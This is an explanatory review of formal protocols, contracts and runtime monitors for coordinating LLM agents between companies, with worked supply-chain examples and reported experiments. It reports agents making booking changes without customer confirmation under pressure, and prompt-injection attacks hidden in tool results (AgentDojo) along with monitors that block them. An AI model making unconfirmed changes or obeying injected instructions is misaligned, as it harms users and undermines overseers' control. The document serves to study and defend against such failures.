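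Three lines of research use this method. Message sequence charts, an international telecommunications standard, show each party as a vertical line and each message as an arrow. The language behind ZipperGen builds on them. In choreographic programming, the global text is a program, and a compiler turns it into one program per party. With multiparty session types, the global text is a type, comparable to the types that stop a programmer from adding a number to a name. Each party can write its own program, and a type-checker checks it against that party's part of the global type. This suits separate companies because each keeps its own code. However, the standard version rejects some global texts because it requires parties not involved in a decision to behave consistently whatever the outcome.

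In *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types*, McDermott and Yoshida (2026) name three guarantees that session types can provide: freedom from deadlock; communication safety, which means that no party receives a message of an unexpected kind; and liveness, which here means that a party that wants to communicate with another eventually does. Companies that already have agents can describe what each one sends and receives, and have a program check whether the combination has the desired property, without starting from a global text.

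### What the proofs leave open

These guarantees concern the pattern of messages. Bollig and colleagues treat every language model call, tool use and human decision as a closed box with inputs and outputs of known types. Their method can ensure that a human approves an action before it happens, but not that the approval is wise. Similarly, the supplier's agent can send a confirmation at the right moment even if it doesn't have the dressings.

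In a small test, they separated coordination errors from content errors. Six language models each had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run, to write a ZipperGen text that split a calculation among three calculators. In 32 of the 60 runs, automatic checks rejected every attempt before anything was executed. The other 28 runs each produced a text that passed the checks and ran to completion, but six of these texts gave the wrong number. Under the instructions, the whole answer should be 0 if the calculation involved a division by zero. The six faulty texts set only the result of the division to 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 passed the checks on the first attempt in all ten runs, but four of its answers were wrong.

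The proof also assumes that every loop ends, and it does not guarantee that every call to a model returns. If the carrier's model never produces a slot, the supplier waits forever. This does not count as a deadlock, because the carrier could still send the slot. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work, but companies need them. A timeout is a branch that somebody has to decide and announce. If the supplier gives up at hour 12 and refuses the order, it must tell both the carrier and the hospital, and the text must specify what happens to a slot the carrier has already sent.

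### Holding a language model to its part

A type-checker can compare an ordinary program with its part of a protocol before the program runs. It cannot do this for a language model, so Sikaroudi's library, Concordat, controls what the model can do at each step. The developer declares in which state of the protocol each tool is available and which state follows. On every turn, the library offers the model only the tools for the current state. If the model calls a different tool, it gets an error message and the tool does not run. Some steps are reserved for people, so the model can request approval for a refund, for example, but only a person can grant it. The library also rejects any protocol containing a state that can never reach a final state.

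In the airline test, the agent could use the tools that change bookings only after the customer sent a message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah". The customers, played by language models, objected to the agent's first request for confirmation with remarks such as "just do it and stop asking", and said yes only if the agent asked again. The comparison agent had the same rule in its instructions but could use every tool at any time.

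| Model | How the agent got the rule | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | instructions only | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | instructions only | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zero breach counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same search for a "yes" both unlocked the tools and counted the breaches. That search would accept "yes, but not that one", and Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use. The comparison agent's breaches are more informative, as are the pass rates, which did not differ significantly between the agents with either model. With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule in any of the 50 tasks run with Haiku, so a test without pressure from customers would have missed the comparison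 agent's breaches.

Blocking an action does not determine what the model does instead. In 13 of the Haiku runs, the comparison agent passed and the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent had handed the customer over to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then added three sentences telling the agent to restate the change and ask again. In the GPT-4.1 runs that followed, the Concordat agent handed over 7 customers and the comparison agent handed over 11. The model changed along with the instructions, so the three sentences may not have caused the improvement.

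Concordat governs a single agent, and Sikaroudi names protocols among several parties as a future extension. The columns of the projection table suggest how this could work. The hospital would give its agent the tool for sending an address only after the supplier had announced that the dressings were in stock. This would prevent the agent from sending the address too early, but it could still send the wrong one.

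### Fixing information instead of message order

A fixed sequence can be stricter than the business requires. A carrier needs the address from the hospital and the weight from the supplier before it can assign a van, but it does not matter which arrives first. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, therefore use protocols that state what information each message needs and what it adds. Their example is a purchase:

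| Message | Sender | Needs | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | buyer | nothing | order number, item |
| Quote | seller | order number, item | price |
| Buy | buyer | order number, item, price | outcome |
| Reject | buyer | order number, price | outcome |

The quote comes after the request without a separate ordering rule, because the seller does not know the item until the request arrives. Each piece of information can have only one value per order number. Buy and Reject both set the outcome, so the buyer cannot send both for the same order.

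A program called an adapter records the messages an agent has sent and received. It works out which messages the agent can send next and presents them as partly completed forms. The agent's own logic completes a form or ignores it. Because the agent never has to deal with the order of arrival, the method works even on a network that delivers messages out of order or loses some, if the sender resends lost messages.

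With such a specification, the parties could easily spot the circle among the hospital, the supplier and the carrier in the "needs" column before anyone built an agent. The address would need the confirmation, the confirmation would need the slot, and the slot would need the address, so no agent would ever receive a form for any of the three messages.

Christie and colleagues prove that agents built with Kiko can reach only states that the protocol allows. They do not prove that an order makes progress, because an agent's logic may leave every form blank. Messages can also conflict when they cross in transit. In one extension of the purchase, the seller may withdraw a quote, and the buyer may accept it only if it does not know of a withdrawal. If the buyer accepts just as the seller withdraws, both messages are valid when sent, so the parties have to agree beforehand which one counts.

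#### A test on an industry standard

*Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) applies a related language, Langshaw, to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a Google-led standard that lets shopping agents buy from merchants. UCP describes its checkout in data formats, prose and examples. The Langshaw version states who may take each action and who may set each piece of information. For example, only the shopper's agent can set the items, and only the merchant's agent can set the totals. The Langshaw version also states which actions exclude each other and when a checkout is complete.

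Writing this down exposed assumptions that UCP leaves unstated, including that the shopper's agent waits for a reply before it acts again. If the agent changes the basket and immediately completes the purchase, the second message could arrive first, and the merchant would sell the old basket. In the Langshaw version, nobody can change an existing checkout. The agent cancels it and creates a new one, so it is always clear which version the shopper is buying. But the merchant cannot tell a revision from a genuine cancellation.

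An agent built on this version completed checkouts with Google's reference server, using a program that translated between the two formats. The agent had 97 lines of code and the translator 163, whereas Google's sample client had 915. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new agent, because a general library enforced the protocol for it. Still, the test suggests that one company can adopt a formal protocol while the other keeps its existing system. Christie and colleagues tested only the interactions between shopper and merchant, not those with payment providers, and did not check every rule of the standard.

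### Recording who owes what to whom

An information protocol settles which messages an agent can send, but not what the agent owes once it has sent them. A commitment records such an obligation in four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

For the dressings, one commitment could be:

C(supplier, hospital, the hospital has paid, the carrier has the dressings by hour 14)

When the hospital pays, the supplier's obligation becomes unconditional. The supplier fulfils it by handing over the dressings on time, or the hospital, as the creditor, can release the supplier from it. If neither happens by hour 14, the supplier is in breach. The commitment doesn't fix the order of events, so the supplier may hand over the dressings before the payment arrives. An insurer may also pay in the hospital's place if the parties accept this as payment.

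An agent contract also has a condition and a result, called the assumption and the guarantee, but unlike a commitment, it does not specify who may waive the guarantee. Under a commitment, if the hospital finds enough dressings in another building, its agent can release the supplier without anyone amending a contract.

Two companies can disagree about which commitments exist because one may act on a message that the other has not yet received. Christie and colleagues criticise earlier systems for keeping all commitments in one central store or failing to handle delayed messages properly. They suggest that Kiko's adapter could offer the agent the fulfilment of a commitment as another form to complete.

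#### Promising only one's own behaviour

A commitment is of little use if the debtor never agreed to it. Promise theory, a way of describing independent agents that dates from 2004, starts from the rule that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* applies this rule to a seller that delivers through a third party, as the supplier does. Because the carrier drives the van, the supplier can promise the hospital delivery of the dressings only on condition that the carrier promises to deliver them, and it must also promise to use the carrier's service. The carrier makes its own promise to the hospital, on condition that it receives the parcel.

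Each offer also needs an acceptance. The carrier has to agree to take parcels from the supplier, and the hospital has to agree to receive them from the carrier. Under this rule, a line in a global text such as "the carrier sends a slot" is only a proposal until the carrier accepts it. Full assurance requires many promises in long supply chains, because their number grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. The paper acknowledges that, in practice, people often choose to trust each other instead.

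Promise theory also makes the receiver responsible for the outcome, so the hospital should plan for the carrier to fail, for instance by having a second carrier ready. This is sensible advice but a poor rule for deciding who broke a contract. A carrier that promised delivery within six hours and took nine has broken its promise, however well the hospital prepared.

### Public protocols and private decisions

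A protocol between companies should fix only what the companies rely on from each other and leave the rest to each company. A standard example of a choreography fixes more than that, because it has a buyer ask a bookseller for a price and buy the book if the price is below its budget. Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, object that a real buyer may refuse a book it can afford, and that a real seller may base the price on what it thinks the buyer will pay. Choreographies assume the parties cooperate and do not explain why an agent would follow the protocol.

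Pact, a language from the Basis Research Institute, replaces the fixed rules for setting and accepting the price with open choices. Each party also declares what it values, such as the quality of the book, but not how much, since no sensible buyer would reveal that. The protocol also marks facts that neither party controls. With these additions, the protocol describes a game, and each agent can use its own guesses about the other side to work out whether joining is worthwhile.

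Gopinathan and colleagues tried this on the bookseller example with a program in which each side models how the other reasons. A naive buyer took a high price as a sign of high quality, so the seller charged a high price whatever the quality. When the buyer reasoned further ahead, it relied less on the price. The work is preliminary, and its designers have not yet formally defined the language's meaning or proved that the translation into games is correct. But it addresses a gap in the proofs about deadlock, which assume that every party keeps following the protocol even if it would gain by abandoning it.

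A company can change its private decisions without consulting anyone. The supplier may start to quote lower prices to regular customers, for example, because the protocol requires a quote but does not determine the amount. Concordat restricts changes to the steps themselves. A new version of an agent may add steps, but every sequence that remains after hiding them must be one that the old version allowed. The supplier could therefore add a quality check before the confirmation, but not an express route that confirms an order without a slot. The rule does not require the new version to keep every option, so an agent that refused all orders could pass.

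Reversing two steps in an agent's program can be harmless or can leave every agent waiting. In the projected programs, the hospital sends the address and then waits for the confirmation. If its engineers reverse these steps, the original circle returns and all three agents wait. The carrier waits for the address and then sends the slot. If it can choose a slot without the address, it can safely send the slot first, because the address will stay in the queue until the carrier reads it. The theory that McDermott and Yoshida use, asynchronous subtyping, defines exactly which changes of this kind are safe. No program can determine this in every case, so practical tools apply stricter tests that may reject some safe changes.

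With information protocols, a company may not have to change its private code even when the public protocol changes. In one Kiko example, the seller delivers once it has the payment information. When the parties later add a bank that pays on the buyer's behalf, the seller's logic stays the same because it depends on the payment information, not on who sends it.

### Two sound protocols that block each other

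Companies often deal with each other under several protocols at once. Suppose the hospital and the supplier use two:

- Returns: the hospital reports a damaged box, and the supplier sends a credit note.
- Payment: the supplier sends an invoice, and the hospital pays it.

Neither protocol can deadlock by itself, but the two can deadlock together. The hospital's agent does not pay until it has the credit note, so that it can deduct the amount. The supplier's agent does not issue credit notes to customers with unpaid invoices. Once the hospital has reported the damage and the supplier has sent the invoice, each agent waits for the other.

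Both agents have sent only permitted messages in a permitted order. The circular wait depends on two private rules that appear in neither protocol, so checking the protocols separately cannot reveal it. Projecting each protocol separately does not help either, because the hospital's real program combines the two results and adds a wait between them that the proof does not cover.

Such connections are common because they are useful. Kiko is designed to present an agent with the forms from all its protocols together. In one of its examples, a buyer asks for approval under a second protocol before completing a purchase. A hospital whose finance department must approve large orders needs a similar connection.

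The hospital and the supplier can prevent the deadlock if each declares any message it holds back in one protocol while waiting for something in another, and what it is waiting for. A program could then search for circular waits across all their protocols. Once it found this one, the two parties could combine returns and payments into a single protocol, which would have to put either the credit note or the payment first. The declarations would reveal some internal policies, such as the supplier's rule about unpaid invoices, but only those that can hold up the other party.

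## Composing contracts that agents keep only some of the time

The calculations so far have assumed that every agent does what its contract requires in every run. The supplier can rarely show this for an agent built on a language model, because the model's output is partly random and customers will send messages that nobody tried in testing. Tests can put an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, but they cannot show that it never fails.

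Ordinary code can enforce a weight limit, but it cannot determine whether a substitute dressing suits the ward. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) prefer yes-or-no guarantees where engineers can achieve them. They argue that guarantees for a whole system should be probabilistic, because both the model's output and its surroundings vary. The supplier could then promise to keep its contract on, say, 95% of orders.

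### What a 95% promise means

Bhardwaj (2026) defines such a promise precisely in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*. Each contract has preconditions, hard rules, soft rules and recovery actions. Breaking a hard rule even once is a breach, but an agent may break a soft rule if it recovers soon enough.

Let C_soft(t) be the share of soft rules that the agent satisfies at step t. The agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session if, given the preconditions, two statements are true:

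- With probability at least p, the agent keeps every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever C_soft(t) falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps and before the session ends.

Suppose the supplier's agent has two hard rules: no parcel over 20 kg, and no substitute without the hospital's consent. It also has ten soft rules, such as quoting the order number in every message. Let p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 2. The agent may break one soft rule at any time, because that leaves its score at 0.9. If it breaks three at once, its score drops to 0.7, and it has two steps to get back to 0.9. An unapproved substitute is a breach whatever the agent does next.

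The definition gives a weaker guarantee than it may seem to. Because p covers a whole session, its value depends on the session's length. If each step carried an independent 0.1% risk of breaking a hard rule, 95% of 50-step sessions would have no violations, but only 61% of 500-step sessions. Each of the two statements also holds with probability p separately, so at p = 0.95 the agent might satisfy both in only 90% of sessions. The recovery window limits the length of each lapse but not the number of lapses, so with k = 2 an agent could spend two of every three steps below the threshold and still comply.

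Readers have already interpreted the three parameters differently. Bensalem and colleagues describe δ as the statistical confidence behind p, but Bhardwaj defines it as the tolerated shortfall. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the August 2026 sequel, corrects supporting documents that had replaced the recovery condition with a stricter rule that the soft score may never fall below 1 − δ. Two companies that agree on (0.95, 0.1, 2) should therefore write out what the three numbers mean.

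Bhardwaj tested the framework on single agents in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, and recovery from soft violations ranged from 17% to 100%. Agents with contracts also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. According to the sequel, this comparison mostly measures the value of having a monitor, because an agent without one cannot report soft violations.

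### Agents in sequence

Suppose the supplier and the carrier each keep their contracts on 95% of the hospital's orders. How often both succeed depends on whether they fail on the same orders. Out of 1,000 orders, each company fails on 50. If the supplier fails only at weekends, when it is short of packers, and the carrier fails only in weekday traffic, their failures never coincide and 900 orders succeed. If snow causes every failure, both companies fail on the same 50 orders and 950 succeed. Multiplying the two rates, 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, assumes that the failures are independent, in which case they coincide on 2.5 orders on average and 902.5 succeed.

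The general limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For m agents with reliabilities p₁, …, p_m,

max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

For the supplier and the carrier, the bounds are 0.90 and 0.95. For four agents with a reliability of 0.75 each, the bounds are 0 and 0.75. The lower bound is 0 because each agent could spoil a different quarter of the orders, leaving none intact. The product of the four reliabilities is 0.316. For m agents, the lower bound is 0 whenever their average reliability is at most 1 − 1/m.

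With reliable agents, however, the hospital loses very little by relying on the lower bound. If it wants 95% of orders to succeed, it can divide the allowed 5% of failures equally among three agents, so each must keep its contract on about 98.3% of the hospital's orders. Together they will then succeed on at least 95% of orders however their failures are related. If their failures were independent, the figure would be 95.1%, so companies with agents this reliable don't need to assume independence.

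The assumption is easy to overlook because one form of multiplication is always correct:

P(supplier and carrier succeed) = P(supplier succeeds) × P(carrier succeeds, given that the supplier did)

The carrier probably measured its 95% over all its customers, not over this supplier's successful handovers. If this supplier meets its deadlines by handing over everything at rush hour, the carrier will do worse on the supplier's parcels than on average. Bhardwaj's rule for a chain of agents therefore requires that, given a valid handoff, the carrier's success does not depend on the supplier's. The chain's reliability is then at least p_supplier × p_carrier × p_handoff, where p_handoff is the probability that the handoff is valid. According to the sequel, the February paper stated this independence condition but never tested it.

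### Agents that check each other

Now suppose that one of the supplier's agents writes the packing list and another reviews it. Each gets 10% of orders wrong, and a wrong parcel leaves the warehouse only if both do. Independence predicts 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the two fail together in 90% of the cases where either fails, their joint failure rate x satisfies

x / (0.1 + 0.1 − x) = 0.9

so x is about 9.5%. The reviewer then catches about one error in twenty, instead of nine in ten. Without any information about the overlap, x could be anything from 0 to 10%, and at 10% the reviewer adds nothing.

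When agents tend to fail on the same orders, a sequence is therefore more reliable than the product of their success rates implies, because fewer orders are spoiled in total, but a reviewer is less useful because it misses more of the errors it is there to catch.

Companies can swap agents less freely under probabilistic contracts. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, postulates that any two agents satisfying the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts. But two reviewers with the same 90% reliability can differ greatly in how many of one writer's errors they catch. When agents always keep their contracts, the composed guarantee still holds after any replacement that meets the same contract. Under probabilistic contracts, only the bounds calculated from each agent's own reliability still hold after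 a swap, and any figure based on measured joint failures needs new measurements.

### How often copies of one model fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports an experiment on this overlap. The team fixed its hypotheses and methods in advance, then ran 18,000 missions in which an upstream agent did part of a retail or financial task and handed over to a downstream agent. The tasks included adding up orders, applying refund policies and screening transactions against a watchlist. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had kept its hard rules, so the scores did not depend on a language model's judgement.

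The upstream agent always ran Mistral Small 24B and failed on 38–39% of missions. The downstream agent ran one of three models, with 6,000 missions each:

| Downstream model | Downstream agent failed | Both failed | Both, if independent | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
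| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the downstream agent's odds of failure after an upstream failure divided by its odds of failure after an upstream success. It is 1 if failures are independent.

The failures of two copies of one model were much more closely linked than those of two different models, by both the share of failures in common and the odds ratio. Both agents failed on slightly more missions with Ministral because Ministral failed so often overall. Copies were also more closely linked in smaller secondary tests of two other arrangements. In one of these, two agents ran the same model throughout while the team changed a third agent's model. The link between the first two did not change detectably, which is good evidence that the change of model caused the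 differences elsewhere.

The results do not show whether changing the vendor helps once the models differ. The team had predicted that it would. In the main test, the share of failures in common was higher with a different vendor, but only because Ministral is a weaker model that often failed alone. The odds ratio corrects for such differences and showed no significant difference between vendors, which the paper reports as a null result. This is weak evidence that vendors don't matter, because each group contained only one model and the odds ratio was lower with a different vendor in all three arrangements, significantly so in one.

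With Gemma, a different model, the agents' failures were still far from independent. Both agents failed on 33.1% of missions, more than twice the predicted 14.0%. Some of this overlap probably comes from very hard tasks, which any model can fail. Some may come from the handoff, because the downstream agent works on the upstream agent's output. But the handoff can't explain all of it, because two copies of Mistral that worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output still failed together in 83–85% of the cases where either failed. Their situation is closer to that of a reviewer who checks the order afresh. With the same overlap, the writer and reviewer above would both fail about 9% of the time.

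These percentages do not apply to better agents. In another secondary test, Grok 4.5 took the upstream role and failed on only 1.7% of 1,901 missions, while the downstream Mistral agent failed on 5.9%. If the failures were independent, there would have been about two joint failures, but there were 33. The failures were still strongly linked, but joint failures made up only 29% of the missions where either agent failed, because Mistral also failed many times on its own.

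The same data also show that overlap helps when agents work in sequence. Both copies of Mistral succeeded in 59.7% of missions, whereas multiplying their success rates gives 38.1%. A company that multiplied the rates would have underestimated its chances if it needed both agents to succeed, and overestimated its protection if it relied on one agent to catch the other's errors.

The work is a preprint by three researchers, one of whom is affiliated with Qualixar, the developer of the software under test. They recorded their plan in their own repository rather than with an outside registry. The main models were mid-sized open ones, and the paper makes no claim about the most capable models. The substitutes differed from Mistral in ability as well as identity, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The general finding has some outside support from McDonnell and colleagues,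 whom the paper cites. They studied three agents built from conventional learning algorithms and found joint errors 3.53 times as frequent as they would be if the agents erred independently.

### Calculating a floor from partial records

A company may have records of how its agents perform alone and in pairs without having run the whole team. The sequel describes how to use those records to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the team's performance.

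If agents A, B and C each succeed on 60% of orders, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%, then all three succeed together on at least 33%. The orders on which A and B both succeed and those on which A and C both succeed all fall within A's 60%, so the two groups must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of orders. All three agents succeed on the orders in this overlap. The individual rates alone would give a lower bound of zero.

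For larger teams, a computer does this with a linear programme, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value that a set of linear conditions allows. Four agents can succeed or fail in 2⁴ = 16 patterns. The programme searches for probabilities of these patterns that match the records and make success by all four as rare as possible. Because the records come from a limited sample, it uses a range for each measured rate. The ranges are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, they all contain the true values. The resulting minimum is the certified floor, and it requires no assumption about how the agents' failures are related.

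The researchers applied this to 717 missions with four copies of Mistral. Individual and pair records gave a certified floor of 0.2455, and adding the records for every group of three raised it to 0.4116. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the missions, and counting those successes directly gives a floor of about 0.50 at 95% confidence. The linear programme is therefore useful only when nobody has records of the whole team working together. For example, a hospital may have dealt with its supplier, carrier, customs broker and warehouse in various combinations, but never with all four on one order.

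Fitting a standard statistical model to the records can overstate how often all the agents succeed together. For the three agents above, a common model that attributes correlated failures to one hidden cause predicts that all three succeed on 39.2% of orders, but the true figure could be 33% with the same individual and pair rates. In simulations of this case, a lower bound from the model that should have been correct in 95% of trials was correct in 36% with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data moved the bound closer to the model's wrong estimate. The floor from the linear programme was correct in every trial.

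The method assumes that missions are independent of one another. Bensalem and colleagues warn that the steps of an agent's run are not independent, since each depends on what came before. The sequel avoids part of this problem by counting whole missions, and it found little dependence between them. Allowing for more dependence than the sequel measured lowered the floors by at most 2.7 percentage points. The number of patterns is a more serious limit, since twenty agents have over a million, and the paper recommends the method only for small teams.

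### Certifying while orders come in

Companies rarely fix the number of test orders in advance. They watch the success rate and stop testing when it looks good, so they are likely to mistake a lucky streak for reliability. The sequel's alternative works like a series of bets.

Suppose the hospital wants evidence that more than 80% of its orders succeed. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies the score by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. It issues a certificate if the score reaches 20. If each order's chance of success is never above 80%, whatever happened on earlier orders, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore check the score after every order and stop whenever it likes. Twenty-six successes in a row are enough for a certificate, and each failure adds about six to the number of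 successes needed. In simulations with various multipliers, at most 4.71% of the runs that did not deserve a certificate received one.

The hospital needs to know only whether each order succeeded as a whole. It needs no information about the agents and no assumption about how their failures are related. But the certificate describes past performance. In a check of the software, a certified process kept its certificate through 340 consecutive failures. This is correct under the theory, but a hospital that wants to know how its partners perform now has to start a new test.

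### Does a safe agent need three layers?

These methods measure reliability from outside. Bensalem and colleagues propose a structure inside each agent that would let its owner measure reliability in parts. They divide the checks into three layers, and illustrate them with a care-home robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18:

- The user layer checks the plan before the robot moves, and rejects a visit during rest hours, for example.
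- The operational layer checks whether current conditions permit the plan. It blocks Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a probabilistic contract, and its guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The probability that the robot is safe is then

p_U × p_(O|U) × p_(F|OU)

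where p_(O|U) is the operational layer's success rate when the user layer has succeeded, and p_(F|OU) is the functional layer's when both have. This is the same correct form of multiplication as for the supplier and the carrier, so it needs no independence.

The paper claims that this structure is required because someone must check that the plan is authorised before the robot acts, check the robot's surroundings once sensors can observe them, and check its movements as they happen. It argues that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages either fails one of these requirements or "implicitly" rebuilds the three stages inside one component. The second possibility makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because a single program that performs all three checks at the right times counts as a hidden three-layer design. The argument shows that the checks must happen at different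 times, but not that they need three separate components. The better reason for separating them is that an auditor can then test each one, which makes the design more convenient to check and easier to trust but doesn't make separation necessary.

The demands also suit a robot better than an ordering agent, because the supplier's agent only sends a confirmation and has no continuous movement to control. The paper rejects checking everything in advance against the worst case because this would block too many actions. That is a practical judgement, and it may be wrong for a simple task. The paper reports no experiments. It cites a benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but acknowledges that such results do not prove its argument.

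One of their formulas is also wrong when all three layers can fail together, which matters most here because layers that run on one model are the most likely to do so. The formula gives a lower bound on safety by starting with p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 and adding, for each pair of layers, the probability that both fail. This counts the triple failure too often. If each layer succeeds 90% of the time, and whenever one fails, all three do, the system is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0. The product formula does not have this error.

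The architecture covers one agent under one principal. Bensalem and colleagues say that agents dealing with each other would need an additional layer to trace each instruction back to a verified human. They also suggest "robust" contracts, which companies could use sooner. Under an ordinary contract, a parcel just over the weight limit, at 20.1 kg, frees the carrier from its deadline. A robust contract would instead weaken the guarantee in proportion to the excess, for example by giving the carrier one extra hour for each kilogram over the limit. This works for hours and kilograms because the parties can measure how far an assumption has failed, but no comparable measure exists yet for the meaning of a message.

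### When the other side's model is unknown

Suppose the hospital's agent checks the supplier's packing lists, and the supplier will not reveal which model wrote them, so the two agents may be running the same one. The hospital can still certify how often its orders succeed by counting them. It can also add up the failure rates that its partners promise for its orders, as with the 5% budget, to get a minimum success rate that holds whatever models they use. But it should not assume that its own agent's checks make the packing lists safer. If each agent fails on 10% of orders, they may fail on the same ones, so the hospital has to plan for a wrong parcel on up to 10% of its orders.

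The hospital needs to know how often both agents are wrong about the same order, and it can't work this out from the name of the supplier's model. If both sides ran the same model, the hospital would know only to expect a large overlap. If they ran different models, it still couldn't multiply the failure rates, since Mistral and Gemma failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The hospital can measure the overlap without the supplier's help by having a porter open a random sample of accepted parcels and compare them with the original orders. If 299 sampled orders in a row are free of undetected errors, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its orders contain an error that both agents missed. A barcode program that compares the boxes with the order would reduce the risk further, because it doesn't run on a language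 model and so can't share one's mistakes.

These results hold only for the agents that produced them. If the supplier changes its model without notice, the porter's sample no longer describes the pair of agents in use. The hospital could guard against this by starting a new betting test every month, but each test has up to a 5% chance of issuing a false certificate, so the risk adds up over a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the hospital would have to raise the required score from 20 to 240. Earning a certificate in a month with no failures would then take 47 successful orders instead of 26.

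## Checking performance and finding who broke the contract

A certificate that 80% of orders succeed doesn't help with an order that is failing now. To stop a breach or find out afterwards who committed it, the parties need a monitor, a program that compares an agent's actions with its contract. It can check an action beforehand and block it if it would breach the contract, or check a finished record and report what went wrong.

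### From a written rule to a check on each call

Take the rule that the supplier's agent may not pack a substitute brand until the hospital has agreed. ContrAgent, the system that *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* introduces, works on an agent's tool calls, because only these have effects outside the agent. Suppose the supplier's agent has one tool that asks the hospital for consent and another that orders the packing. Ordinary code can test each call for two facts:

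- a: the agent asked the hospital, and the answer was yes
- s: the agent is ordering a substitute to be packed

The rule then becomes a formula in temporal logic, where U means "until" and G means "always":

(¬s U a) ∨ G ¬s

Either the agent packs no substitute until the hospital has said yes, or it never packs one. ContrAgent translates the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state according to each call:

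| Current state | After a yes | After packing a substitute | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Free | Broken | Waiting |
| Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The agent first looks up the stock, and the automaton stays in Waiting. If the agent then tried to pack a substitute, the automaton would move to Broken, and nothing later could satisfy the formula. ContrAgent would therefore block the call before the tool runs, remove it from the record and report the missing step to the agent. The agent asks the hospital, which refuses, so the automaton stays in Waiting. The agent then asks about a second brand, and the hospital agrees. The automaton moves to Free, and the agent can pack.

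It can now pack even the brand that the hospital refused, because the formula doesn't include brands. A better rule would compare the brand in the packing call with the brand the hospital approved, which ContrAgent's tests allow. The supplier should also start a new automaton for each order, so that one approval does not cover the whole year.

Code outside the automaton compares numbers, such as the weight in a call with 20 kg or a running total with a limit, and gives the automaton only "true" or "false". A second automaton tracks the assumption, and the two together produce one of three verdicts. The contract has failed if the guarantee can no longer hold but the assumption still can. It is idle if the assumption can no longer hold, and otherwise it is active. A language model may help draft the formulas from a policy document, with a person reviewing them, but no language model takes part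 in the checking.

### Four tests of ContrAgent

The paper reports results on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Comparison | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service | No procedure given: 91% of permitted tasks completed, 32% of forbidden ones blocked | 90% completed, 98% blocked |
| AgentDojo | Resist instructions that attackers hid in tool results (recorded runs, 22 models) | No defence: 18.0% of attacks succeeded | 5.3% succeeded |
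| R-Judge | Pick out the unsafe runs among 571 records | GPT-4o as judge: F1 score of 74.4% | F1 score of 91.8% |
| τ²-bench | Score recorded customer-service runs for results and for rule-keeping | Claude 3.7, results only: 25–60% of tasks solved in all four attempts | 0% solved in all four attempts without a broken rule |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged runs that were really unsafe with the share of unsafe runs that the checker flagged.

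Of the four, only SOPBench tested live enforcement. In its other comparisons, putting the procedure into the agent's instructions blocked 94% of forbidden tasks, but the agent then completed only 64% of permitted ones. A second language model that judged every call blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted ones. With a weaker model, the instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

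The rules themselves were less complete than these figures suggest. When the researchers replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the same library of contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. They attribute the misses to rules the library lacked, because correcting the most influential test of events raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points.

On AgentDojo, ContrAgent took each task's list of legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference material. A company would have to compile that list itself. Of the attacks ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. The zero on τ²-bench comes mostly from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 solved 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks cleanly in the three areas tested. Two of the three researchers are from Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out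 of its open-source software. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may break the rules less often without a checker.

### What a monitor of one run can decide

A monitor can decide any safety property whose events it can read. For these properties, ContrAgent's live check and its later check of the full record agree as long as the assumption held.

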